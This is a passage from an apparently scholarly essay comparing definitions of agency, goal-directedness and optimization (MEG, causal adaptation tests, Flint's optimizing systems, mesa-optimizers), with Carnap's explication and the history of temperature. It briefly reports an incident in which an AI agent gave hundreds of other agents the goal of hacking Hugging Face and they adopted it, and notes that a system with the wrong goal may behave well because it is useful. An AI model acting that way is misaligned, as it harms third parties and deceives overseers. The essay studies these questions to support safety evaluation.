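Kenton and colleagues object that this approach considers only what a system actually does, so a stone that happens to fit a pipe perfectly could count as an agent. It also can't tell whether a system is an agent from one simple choice, as the mouse's 50 per cent shows. Under their own definition, the adaptation test, a system is an agent if it would change its policy once it learned that its actions had new effects.

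Each variable in the causal model has a mechanism variable, which specifies how that variable depends on its causes. In the example of a mouse on ice, the ordinary variables are the direction the mouse chooses, the square it ends up on, and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. The mechanism for the square is the 0.75 probability that the mouse goes the way it chose, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the 0.9 probability that the cheese is on the right. An experimenter changes a mechanism for a whole series of trials and records the mouse's decision rule once the mouse has stopped learning.

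The procedure for finding agents then goes as follows.

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one of them and see whether the other responds. If the mouse slips three times in four instead of once in four, choosing left becomes the best way to end up on the right, so its rule changes. Its rule also changes if the cheese moves.
2. Separate ends from means by cutting the links that come after each variable. If the mouse's square no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to how slippery the ice is, so its square was only a means. Nothing comes after the cheese, so there is no link to cut, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is.
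3. Check that the response disappears when the mouse's choice has no effects at all. If it didn't, something other than the consequences would be causing it.
4. Label a variable a decision if its mechanism passes these tests, and label whatever it responds to as an end in itself a utility.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right diagram under five assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best possible choice after every change, which no real mouse does. Another is that only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the way just described. This second assumption nearly assumes that the definition is correct, so the theorem shows only that the procedure finds things that adapt to consequences. It doesn't show that every agent, and nothing else, adapts this way. Without the stronger assumptions, the procedure can also find decisions that aren't there.

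The procedure is still useful for catching mistakes. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. Christiano had pointed out that an apparently reasonable diagram of this design treats only the critic as an agent. Anyone who relied on that diagram would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world. The procedure finds two agents with different aims. But it can't be trusted to count agents that share the same utility, because it merges a person and a robot in that situation into a single agent.

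### Predicting better than chance

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start from a utility function and ask what behaviour to expect from a system that pursues it with some level of skill. Many policies achieve the same expected utility, so they choose the most random of these (the one with maximum entropy), which adds no further assumptions about the system. For a single decision, this policy is

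p(action) = e<sup>β × expected utility of the action</sup> / (the sum of the same expression over all available actions)

The number β represents skill. At zero every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. MEG is then

MEG = the largest value, over all β, of the average of [ln p(action) − ln (1 / number of actions)]

where the average is over what the system really does. With several decisions, you add up the terms.

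For a mouse that gets +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, p(towards the cheese) = e<sup>β</sup> / (e<sup>β</sup> + e<sup>−β</sup>). If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best prediction also gives this move a probability of 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. The mouse's MEG is the 0.19 worked out earlier. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the best prediction has an infinite β, and the MEG is 0.69, the maximum.

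Searching over β keeps the score from depending on the scale of the utilities, which is arbitrary. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the perfect mouse's utilities would improve its average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018. When β can vary, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged. But β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is no accident either, and they mention that you could add a minus sign to the score in such cases.

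If you don't know the goal, you can take the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as every function of the mouse's final position.

They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The player starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. A wind blows the player up one square 30 per cent of the time. The player gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere.

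In one experiment, the player followed the best policy but sometimes moved at random. Its MEG for the true reward was 2.4 when it moved at random 10 per cent of the time, 0.20 at 50 per cent and 0.008 at 90 per cent. The fall is expected, but even 2.4 is very low compared with the 37.8 scored by a perfect player with a single goal square. This is probably because serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones under the formula, whereas a player moving at random is as likely to step off a cliff as anywhere else. When the experimenters searched for the best-fitting utility function, the same player scored 26.1. Orseau and colleagues instead assume that agents make serious mistakes as often as minor ones. Two researchers could therefore disagree about an error-prone player just because they assume different patterns of mistakes.

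The other experiment made the goal easier by adding goal squares. A perfect player's MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. When many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of trying. The best score over all the utility functions searched stayed between 32 and 36, because the player always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like a player that wanted only those. (With one goal square this figure was 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward. The search can miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound.)

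### What has to go into the model

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG has limits. Computing it requires trying different policies in the system's environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough, and the calculation may be too slow for large problems. Scores can also change with the circumstances, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get completely different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the world.

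The most serious limit is that the score depends on which variables you choose. As with the stuck thermostat, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some goal about its own actions, so you would learn very little by measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. Leaving out a variable can lower the score. Suppose a robot is told at random to go left or right and always obeys. It scores 0 if you measure only where it ends up, because it goes left half the time, but 0.69 if you include the instruction.

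This matters for current systems, which take many of their goals from other people or programs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face, and they adopted it. A measurement of those agents that left out the messages between them could have missed much of what they were doing. For reasons like this, MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goals, so a low score doesn't show that a system has none.

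The causal definition also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. If a model includes all three, the procedure labels the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the utility. If the model leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if it leaves out only the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility. Each answer is reasonable, since somebody did design the thermometer to be accurate.

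### Two further proposals

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure intended to be easier to compute. Xu and Rivera generate some policies entirely at random, and others by choosing a random reward function and finding a policy that does well on it. A policy's score is the probability of getting it by the second method divided by the probability of getting it by the first. They estimate this ratio by training a classifier to predict which method produced each policy, so a policy that the classifier assigns to the second method with probability 0.8 scores 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The classifier worked fairly well in artificial worlds with ten states, where the best clue was whether the policy ever stayed put. They also altered some taxi-driving policies to get stuck in loops, which should have lowered the scores, but they report that this test failed.

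Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with a problem that someone can consistently interpret it as solving. They don't require this interpretation to predict the machine better than a mechanical description does, and they ignore how the machine came to exist. One machine can therefore be part of several agents, each with a different problem.

### The stone, the thermostat and the mouse

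The table applies the three main definitions to the same systems. A verdict is marked "stated" if the researchers who proposed the definition gave it, and "derived" if it comes from applying their definition to a case they didn't discuss.

| System | Agents and devices | Causal definition | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Device, because Newton's laws describe its path more simply (stated) | Not an agent, because it would not adapt (derived) | 0 if it can only fall; 1.39 per step, the maximum, if the model allows it four directions (derived) |
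| Stone that happens to fit a pipe | Possibly an agent, according to Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent (stated) | Maximum, if the model treats its size as a choice (derived) |
| Thermostat | Borderline (stated) | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with its design process (stated) | 0.69 per reading, the maximum (derived) |
| Mouse that always goes to the cheese | 50 per cent likely to be an agent after one trial, 77 per cent after ten (derived) | Agent, if it adapts when its actions have new effects (stated) | 0.69, the maximum (stated) |

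The stone's high MEG comes from the comparison with chance. If the model includes four possible directions at each step and the stone always goes down, assuming that its goal is to be as low as possible predicts its movement perfectly, while guessing is right a quarter of the time. That gives an MEG of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Dennett would object that we could already predict the stone's movement without any goals. Orseau and colleagues build this objection into their definition by comparing goals with mechanical rules, but MEG has no such comparison. A defender of MEG could rightly answer that nobody should treat a stone's direction as a decision, but then setting up the measurement of agency requires a judgement about agency.

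Any measure that looks only at this behaviour gives the thermostat and the mouse the same score. A thermostat that heats when the room is cold and stops when it is warm has the same record as the mouse, with "cold" and "warm" in place of "left" and "right". After ten readings, five of each kind, the calculation used for the mouse would therefore give a 77 per cent probability that the thermostat is an agent. Orseau and colleagues call the thermostat borderline because its rule and its goal are about equally easy to describe, and the same is true of a mouse that faces only one kind of choice. The causal definition separates them because a living mouse, unlike a thermostat, will learn that its actions have new effects.

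The definitions disagree in the other direction about AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go program that proposes moves without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it, because a full mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. But the network is fixed after training, so it doesn't adapt and would generally fail the causal test.

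MEG and the causal definition also differ in whether they distinguish means from ends. The mouse on ice wants to be on the right only because the cheese is usually there, which the causal procedure detects and MEG doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a target only through some intermediate variable, its MEG score is at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. The mouse on ice scores 0.69 for both its square and its cheese. They see an advantage in this, because a system with plans for next week must also show signs of them tomorrow, so you don't have to wait a week for evidence. But to predict what the mouse would do if the cheese moved, you would need to know whether it was after the square or the cheese.

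### One mouse drawn twice

MacDermott and colleagues show that the causal definition can give different results for essentially the same model. In their example, the position of the cheese affects both which way the mouse moves and whether it gets the cheese. You can draw the position as an ordinary variable, or draw the same causal relationships with some of the variables labelled as mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the version with mechanisms, but the mouse's MEG is the same in both.

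Kenton and colleagues partly answer this by tying mechanisms to repeated trials. They count a change as a change of mechanism only if it lasts for every trial. If the mouse sees the cheese on the left and goes left, it is following its usual rule. If it learns over fifty trials that the cheese is now mostly on the left, and starts going left without looking, its rule has changed.

This works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides what a trial is, but neither a mouse's life in a field nor a long session with a language model is divided into trials. Suppose a model is using software, a command stops working as it did, and the model notices and switches to another. The model fails the test if the whole session counts as one trial, because it has followed a fixed rule, but passes if each command counts as a trial, because it has adapted, even though its weights haven't changed.

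### A maze without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. They mostly criticize MEG, starting with the example of a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Since no route leads to cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy for getting it as any other. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it counts anything as goal-directed towards whatever it can't affect.

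MEG already deals with this, since MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot influence. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in a maze without cheese, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but only because they all score 0. The example does show the opposite fault, that MEG can miss a goal a system has. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of the empty maze is plainly looking for cheese, but it scores 0. MEG could detect that goal only in a maze with cheese.

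In another example, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They aren't sure whether the same result applies, because the mouse's choices can lead through different states to the same end. The proof covers this case, although the wording of the proposition may not. If every policy has the same expected utility, the most random policy with that utility chooses actions uniformly at random, so the goal predicts the mouse's actions no better than chance and the score is 0. This changes only if the model includes something else that the mouse's route affects, such as how long it survives.

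It is much harder to decide how finely to specify a goal. The mouse might want cheese, this particular cheese, or anything that stops it being hungry. If every piece of cheese in the maze is cheddar, "cheese" and "cheddar" predict the same moves and get the same score. None of MEG's propositions helps here, and in CliffWorld the measure scored a narrower goal higher than the one the player had been given. Offering the mouse some brie could distinguish "cheese" from "cheddar", but there is always another distinction to test, such as whether it would still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. This makes it difficult to say exactly what a system's goal is, but it is less of a problem when measuring how goal-directed the system is towards a goal you have already specified.

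They also describe two mice that race for the same cheese and watch each other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other has to work out which. Each mouse's best policy then depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer could hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat that mouse as part of the maze, but this would miss the bluffing.

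Rajcic and Søgaard, who also failed to identify the goals of small neural networks from their weights, conclude that a measurement reveals only how well a system fits the model used to observe it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a good short reply, that a formal measure makes explicit both the interpretation and the goals it is relative to. Two people who use the same variables, utility function and environment will get the same MEG, but the formula gives them no reason to use those variables. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch systems in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, but someone would still have to decide what counts as persistence and what the system is persisting at.

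### Measures from 2026

Recent work on language models has mostly moved away from single formulas. Lassiter and Bent describe FIT-Eval, a 2026 protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades an AI system's purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. The grades are levels that serve as thresholds for managing risk. For purpose, evaluators check whether the system keeps its goal when instructions are ambiguous or when someone tries to divert it. The lowest level is for purely reactive systems with no representation of a goal. AlphaGo's policy network might well be placed there, although Orseau and colleagues treat it as a clear case for the intentional stance.

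A graded scale like this is easier to apply to a commercial chatbot than MEG is, because nobody has to write down a utility function or a causal model. But evaluators have to judge what counts as a stable goal, and an exact definition was meant to replace that sort of judgement. Arghal and colleagues caution against relying on behaviour alone. A capable system with the wrong goal may behave well because good behaviour is useful to it, so they also examine the model's internal representations.

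*Math for AI safety* treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as something mathematicians have yet to supply, and offers the time horizon as a substitute until they do. An AI system's time horizon is the highest task difficulty at which it still succeeds about half the time. This is easy to measure and compare between systems, and doesn't require a definition of "goal". But it can't distinguish a system that tries hard from one that is merely skilled, which Everitt and colleagues designed their block-stacking tasks to do.

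## Definitions of optimization and the cases that break them

Proposed definitions of optimization conflict on simple objects, such as a ball rolling into a valley, although optimization ought to be easier to define than agency. A process can push the world towards some result even if nothing in it has beliefs, and you might be able to measure that push without settling what counts as an agent.

### Ten light switches

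Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank the possible outcomes by preference, find the probability that a random outcome would be at least as good as the one achieved, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

optimization in bits = −log<sub>2</sub> (probability of an outcome at least this good)

Suppose a room has ten light switches and you want as many lights on as possible. The switches have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible settings, and only one turns on every light. Reaching that setting takes −log<sub>2</sub>(1/1,024) = 10 bits of optimization. Eleven settings have at least nine lights on, so getting exactly nine on takes log<sub>2</sub>(1,024/11) ≈ 6.5 bits.

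These figures depend on the ranking. For someone who wants the room dark, every setting is at least as good as having all ten lights on, so the same result scores 0 bits. They also depend on how likely each setting was beforehand. If each switch had a 0.9 probability of being on, all ten would be on by luck 35 per cent of the time, and the result would score 1.5 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* raises this problem by asking what exactly a "random try" is.

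An observer could also choose the ranking after seeing the result. If you toss a coin 30 times, whatever sequence comes up scores 30 bits under a ranking that puts only that sequence at the top. Yudkowsky's answer, which is close to Dennett's, is that an observer should assume a goal only if doing so shortens the description of what happens next and no better description avoids goals altogether. He accepts that this condition depends on what the observer knows, so Nozick's Martians would have no reason to treat us as optimizers.

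The formula also doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. In an example from *Optimisation Measures* (2023), three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that always gets the middle outcome has a utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gets the best or the worst outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of only 2, but scores 0.79 bits.

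Measures that use utilities have a different problem. *Optimisation Measures* lists six reasonable requirements, such as that doubling every utility shouldn't change the score, and that an action that leaves expected utility unchanged should score zero. It proves that any measure that meets all six is expected utility on some choice of scale, so it adds no new information. Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the requirement that a gamble's score be the average of its outcomes' scores. His measure is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would do at least as well as the action did.

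### What would have happened anyway

All these measures need a default, meaning the probability of each outcome if nobody had optimized. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and thinks that working out the default is "the entire problem, basically".

In Yudkowsky's favourite example, a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. To measure how much the friend is optimizing, he could compare the result with that of a driver who turns at random. But he expects the friend to get there, so to construct this comparison he has to ignore the fact that the friend is trying to reach the airport while keeping everything else he knows about cars and roads. *Meaning and Agency*, an essay quoted in a comment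 on *Optimisation Measures*, suggests that an algorithm for doing this would need an "agency detector". If that is right, we can use the measure to assess how well a known agent is doing, but not to find agents.

### Balls, trees and builders

In 2020 the alignment researcher Alex Flint proposed a definition that doesn't require preferences or a default. He defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes everything involved, so the definition doesn't require separating an optimizer from what it optimizes.

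A ball in a valley is an optimizing system. You can put it down anywhere in the valley or knock it sideways as it rolls, and it will still end up at the bottom. But it can recover from only some disturbances. If you carve the ball into a cube, it will stay where it is.

A tree is a better optimizer. The basin includes every arrangement of soil, air and wood that contains a living tree or a viable seed, and the target is a fully grown tree. If you cut off a branch, the tree keeps growing, and some trees grow back from a stump. No single part of the tree does the optimizing, because its DNA can't do anything without the cells around it.

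A heated room with a working thermostat also qualifies, since it returns to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. But a room whose thermostat is stuck on qualifies too. Suppose its heater, always running, keeps the room 25 degrees warmer than the air outside. If it is 5 degrees outside, the room will settle at 30 from any starting temperature. The two rooms behave differently when the weather changes. If the temperature outside falls to −5, the room with the stuck thermostat cools from 30 to 20, while the room with the working thermostat stays at 20.

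Flint's most robust example is a team of people building a house in a sealed chamber, with food, materials and a blueprint. If you knock down a wall, they will rebuild it. A satellite isn't an optimizing system in his sense, because if you push it into a new orbit, it doesn't tend to return to the old one.

These systems also differ greatly in how easy they are to redirect, which Flint calls their retargetability. A tiny change to a robot's memory could make it carry a vase to a different room, but making a ball roll somewhere else would require reshaping the valley.

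### How small a target?

Flint's definition sets no minimum for how much smaller than the basin the target must be. If a difference of one configuration is enough, almost anything that settles down is an optimizing system. A critic also pointed out that you can enlarge the basin artificially. If you add an unused ten-bit number to any program and have the program reset it to zero at every step, the basin becomes 1,024 times larger, because the number could start at any value, but the target stays the same size. You could require the simplest description of the system, but the critic expected the result to still depend on the observer's assumptions.

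The size of the target also depends on what you count. When a metal bar is heated at one end and then left alone, its temperature evens out. The even pattern is a tiny target if you count patterns of temperature, but it almost fills the basin if you count arrangements of atoms, because nearly all the arrangements with that much energy have an even temperature. Flint counts arrangements when he argues that the universe as a whole, which is drifting towards disorder, is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. By the same count, the bar is also at most an extremely weak one.

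A more fundamental objection is that no closed physical system can do what Flint describes. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different exact states never turn into the same one. If a closed system could start in any of a thousand exact states, it could also end in any of a thousand. Flint suggests assuming an outside source of power or setting a time limit. A time limit doesn't answer the objection, because the laws are reversible at every moment.

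Daniel C gives the better reply in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*. Part of a system can converge on a target as long as the rest of the system holds the information about that part's starting state, which can happen in three ways. Suppose you turn on all ten lights without knowing how the switches were set. The ten bits of information about their old positions can leave as waste heat, or you can write the positions down before changing them. If you already had a note of the positions, you could use it to flip only the switches that were off, and no further record or heat would be necessary. The ball in the valley relies on heat, since without friction it would roll back and forth forever.

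This saves Flint's definition, but it now requires specifying which part of the system the target describes. The ball's position converges, while the motions of the air molecules it warms do not. In Yudkowsky's version, we care whether a switch that will save the world is on, but not about the photon of waste heat from setting it. So the choice of variables, which caused trouble for measures of goal-directedness, matters here too.

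### Bottle caps and livers

Under some definitions, a system optimizes something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Filan objected that a bottle cap counts as an optimizer under these definitions, an example that he got largely from Abram Demski.

Yudkowsky can avoid this result, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes the cap more simply than any goal does. Filan is uneasy with this answer because a program might pursue a goal badly, in complicated ways that you could predict from its source code, and he thinks such a program should still count as an optimizer.

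His other example is harder to dismiss. A liver is too complicated to describe in a few words, and without one you would die and stop earning money. It is difficult to think of anything else your liver could do that would make you much richer. But it would be silly to say your liver is optimizing your bank balance.

Filan later described the opposite mistake, where the comparison misses real optimizers, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a robot keeps a bottle full of water, and an identical robot will take over if it stops. Removing the first robot wouldn't change the water level, so by this test it isn't optimizing anything, even though it is keeping the bottle full.

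Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because water that has escaped doesn't tend to go back in. The water just stays in the set of configurations where it started, so the target is no smaller than the basin. A commenter on Filan's essay imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms, which would stay on the bottle whatever anyone tried. That cap does seem to be an optimizer. It differs from an ordinary cap in the range of disturbances it can overcome, as Flint's account would suggest.

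Flint doesn't think there is an answer to whether the liver does the optimizing when a person earns money. The person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This view is sensible for livers but less helpful to a programmer who wants to know which of two programs on a computer to switch off.

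### Why some researchers accept the ball

*Defining optimization*, by Dovetail, a research group that works on the foundations of agency, notes that most attempted definitions include every system with an attractor, which is a set of states that the system settles into. A ball in a valley is one such system. Many people would say that the ball isn't really optimizing, because they expect optimization to be surprising or impressive. Dovetail chooses to "bite this bullet" and counts attractors as optimizers, with agents as the more interesting kind.

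Including the ball is reasonable, since a definition that excluded it for being unimpressive would have to define "impressive". It also simplifies the definition of optimization by leaving more distinctions to the definition of agency. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair suggests that the difference might be that an optimizing process only has to move up a ranking, while an agent has to choose between actions with uncertain results, which requires more than a ranking.

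In Altair's example, the states from worst to best are A, B, C, D and E. One action has a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D, and another has a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions have an expected value of 2.4. If E is worth 5 instead, the ranking of the states is the same but the second action is now better. The ball never faces a choice like this. But another commenter replied that any behaviour fits some utility function, so "has a utility function" can't be the whole definition of an agent.

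### Looking for a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines optimization by what happens inside a system rather than by its behaviour. A system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer because it does no searching, but its designer was one because she searched through possible tools for holding water in a bottle.

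Hubinger and colleagues wanted to distinguish what a trained network is optimized for from what, if anything, it optimizes for. The training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for network weights that score well. Most image classifiers it produces are not optimizers, but it could produce a network that runs its own search, with an objective different from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is the one its search uses, which may differ from the one an observer would infer from its behaviour.

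The search-based definition avoids the trivial goals that trouble behavioural definitions, and in principle you could apply it without running the system, as Filan wanted. But search may not be what matters. To find the lowest point of x² − 6x + 10, a program can start with a guess and repeatedly move it downhill. Hubinger and colleagues would call this program an optimizer. Flint would too, because it recovers if you overwrite its guess. Another program could set the derivative to zero, solve 2x − 6 = 0 and print 3. It gives the same answer without searching and has no guess to overwrite.

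Richard Ngo thinks the definition is a promising start but objects to the words "explicitly represented". He asks what a human brain explicitly represents, if anything. You can point to the lines of code that score a position in an ordinary chess program, but not to their equivalent in a brain or a neural network, so two researchers could agree about every connection in either one and still disagree about whether it represents an objective. Flint's retargetability might help, because if changing one part of a network made it search equally well for something else, it would be fair to say that this part represented the objective. But someone would still have to decide how small the change must be. Ngo also complains that the definition groups gradient descent, which only looks for small local improvements, with a person making plans.

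### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to Hubinger and colleagues, Demski argued that "optimization" covers two kinds of process. In selection, a process tries many options and gets a score for each, and only its final choice matters, as when a program tests thousands of wing designs. In control, a process gets only one attempt, and every action affects what it can do next. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly several routes and then choose the best one.

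Selection is easier to measure than control because the options and the scoring rule are both given, so you can compare the program's choice with a random one. To measure control, you have to say what else the missile might have done and infer what it was aiming for, which brings back the problem of the default.

The definition that Hubinger and colleagues use covers selection, but it covers control only when the controller contains a search. Demski compares five systems to show what this excludes. A bottle cap has no sensors. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it, and a plant is like a very complicated thermostat. A guided missile may also keep track of where its target is, but it probably steers by a formula. A chess program controls the course of a game by searching through possible moves, and it is the only one of the five that clearly meets the definition. Demski thinks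 systems become agent-like somewhere on this list before the chess program.

Control can achieve the best possible result without search. If a hot tub is at 60 degrees Fahrenheit and you want it at 102, the best you can do is leave the heater on until the water is warm enough, so you don't need to search through patterns of turning it on and off. Machine learning can produce similar systems, which evaluate a function they learned earlier instead of working out the best answer each time. *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* describes this as amortized optimization. Such a system could be very capable without being an optimizer in the structural sense. How much searching trained networks do is an empirical question.

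One of Hubinger's co-authors later explained why they had focused on search. Given a very different input, a system that searches will still choose something that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working. He had little confidence in this argument, and the paper says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. He would have preferred a distinction based on behaviour, because a system's behaviour is what causes harm, but none of them had found one.

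Demski couldn't draw an exact line between selection and control. He considered saying that only the final result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. But natural selection, which he counts as selection, has no final result. He ended up treating them more as two ways of analysing a system than as two kinds of system. You can study a chess program as a searcher, by asking how well it finds good moves in its model of the game, or as a controller, by asking how often it wins.

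### Pandemics and missiles

Optimization is easier to define than agency. Flint's definition is close to standard mathematics, and any two people who use the same ranking and default probabilities will get the same number from Yudkowsky's formula, just as two people who use the same reference frame will calculate the same velocity for an object.

But these definitions cover much more than what worried the people who asked for them. A reviewer of Flint's essay pointed out that bacteria spreading through a population would count as optimizing for infection, and runaway global warming as optimizing for heat. Both are dangerous, but preventing them has little to do with aligning an AI. The reviewer proposed that an agent must also learn, so that it can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. That would exclude the ball and the warming climate, but it amounts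 to defining agency again and has the same difficulties as the adaptation test.

The measure's score does not track the danger of AI systems, which comes from how strongly they can optimize. A pandemic could score very highly on a ranking by number of infections, and pressing a button that someone else has wired up to all ten lights scores the same 10 bits as finding and setting every switch yourself. Dovetail could reply that including balls does no harm as long as dangerous AI systems get a high score, just as thermometers are no worse for giving a reading on ice, but this reply would only be good if the score tracked the danger.

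The structural definition has the opposite fault, because it leaves out systems that pursue a target without searching for ways to reach it. A safety team that relied on it would not flag a guided missile that steers by a formula. The definition does come closer to what alignment researchers fear, which is a machine that looks for ways to achieve the wrong objective.

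## Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

Flint's definition counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, and the search-based definition excludes a missile that steers by a formula. Critics treat such results as faults because they clash with ordinary usage. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap would have minded them less, because he thought scientists often make progress by replacing a vague concept with an exact one that matches ordinary usage only roughly. He called this procedure explication.

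### Why whales stopped being fish

The standard example, from Carnap's *O explikaci* (1950), is the word "fish". Before zoology it meant roughly "animal that lives in water", so people who called whales fish were right. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap calls "piscis" to distinguish the two. A piscis is a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and breathes through gills, which excludes whales and seals. Zoologists narrowed the concept because animals that live in water have little else in common, while members of the narrower group have much more. This changed the rule for using the word but didn't refute the old belief about whales. An equally exact definition could have included whales, but it would have been less useful.

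Carnap gives four criteria for a good replacement:

- similarity: in most cases where people used the old concept, they can use the new one, though considerable differences are allowed
- exactness: explicit rules govern its use and connect it to other scientific concepts
- fruitfulness: it appears in many general statements, such as laws or theorems
- simplicity: its definition and laws are as simple as the other three criteria permit

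All four are matters of degree. Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether an explication is correct, because the question it answers is not exact. We can only ask how satisfactory the explication is and whether another would be better.

Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides replacing a concept into two steps. You first make clear, with examples, which use of a word you want to replace, and only then write the rules for the new concept. For example, you might say that you mean "salt" as cooks use it, not as chemists do, and then define it as sodium chloride. Carnap complained that philosophers skip the first step when they try to answer "What is life?" or "What is causality?", and the same mistake is easy to make with "What is agency?"

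If Carnap is right, borderline cases are no objection to an exact definition of agency. Temperature is exact even though "warm" has no sharp boundary. An exact definition can even reclassify clear cases, as happened with whales, which were once considered fish. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) gives the example of Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto. Astronomers couldn't say whether Eris was a tenth planet, so they wrote a definition of "planet" that excluded both Eris and Pluto.

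This is a good answer to the argument that "agent" can't be defined because it is vague. But it doesn't show that a fruitful replacement exists, and for many vague words, such as "untidy", there probably isn't one.

### How warmth became temperature

Temperature is the most encouraging precedent. People first judged warmth by touch. They noticed that fluids expand when things feel warmer, and built thermoscopes, which show which of two things is warmer without giving numbers. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, points out that thermoscopes sometimes contradict touch. Caves, for example, feel warmer in winter, but a thermoscope shows that they are warmer in summer. People first believed the thermoscope because it roughly agreed with touch, but came to trust it over touch because it gave more regular results across places and observers.

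Putting numbers on a thermometer required fixed points, such as the boiling point of water. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on where water boils. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. The steam above boiling water was a steadier standard than the water itself, provided that the pressure was fixed. Granados Mateo (2026) retells this history in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, drawing on Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*.

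Thermometers filled with different liquids can agree at 0 and 100 degrees but disagree in between. When mercury reads 50, alcohol reads 44 and water reads 26, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's book. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, you would already need to know the temperature. De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which ought to give 50 degrees. In his experiments, mercury came closest to the calculated values. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, and John Dalton objected that nobody had established this.

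The French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test, that thermometers of the same type must at least agree with each other. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other. This showed that air was more consistent than mercury, but not that it was right. Regnault was also lucky, because the test couldn't have decided between two types that each passed it but disagreed with one another.

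In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson complained that even the air thermometer's scale was arbitrary, because it depended on a particular substance. Sadi Carnot had argued that the work an ideal engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures of its hot and cold ends, whether it runs on air or steam. Thomson therefore chose a scale on which a unit of heat yields the same work for each degree it falls.

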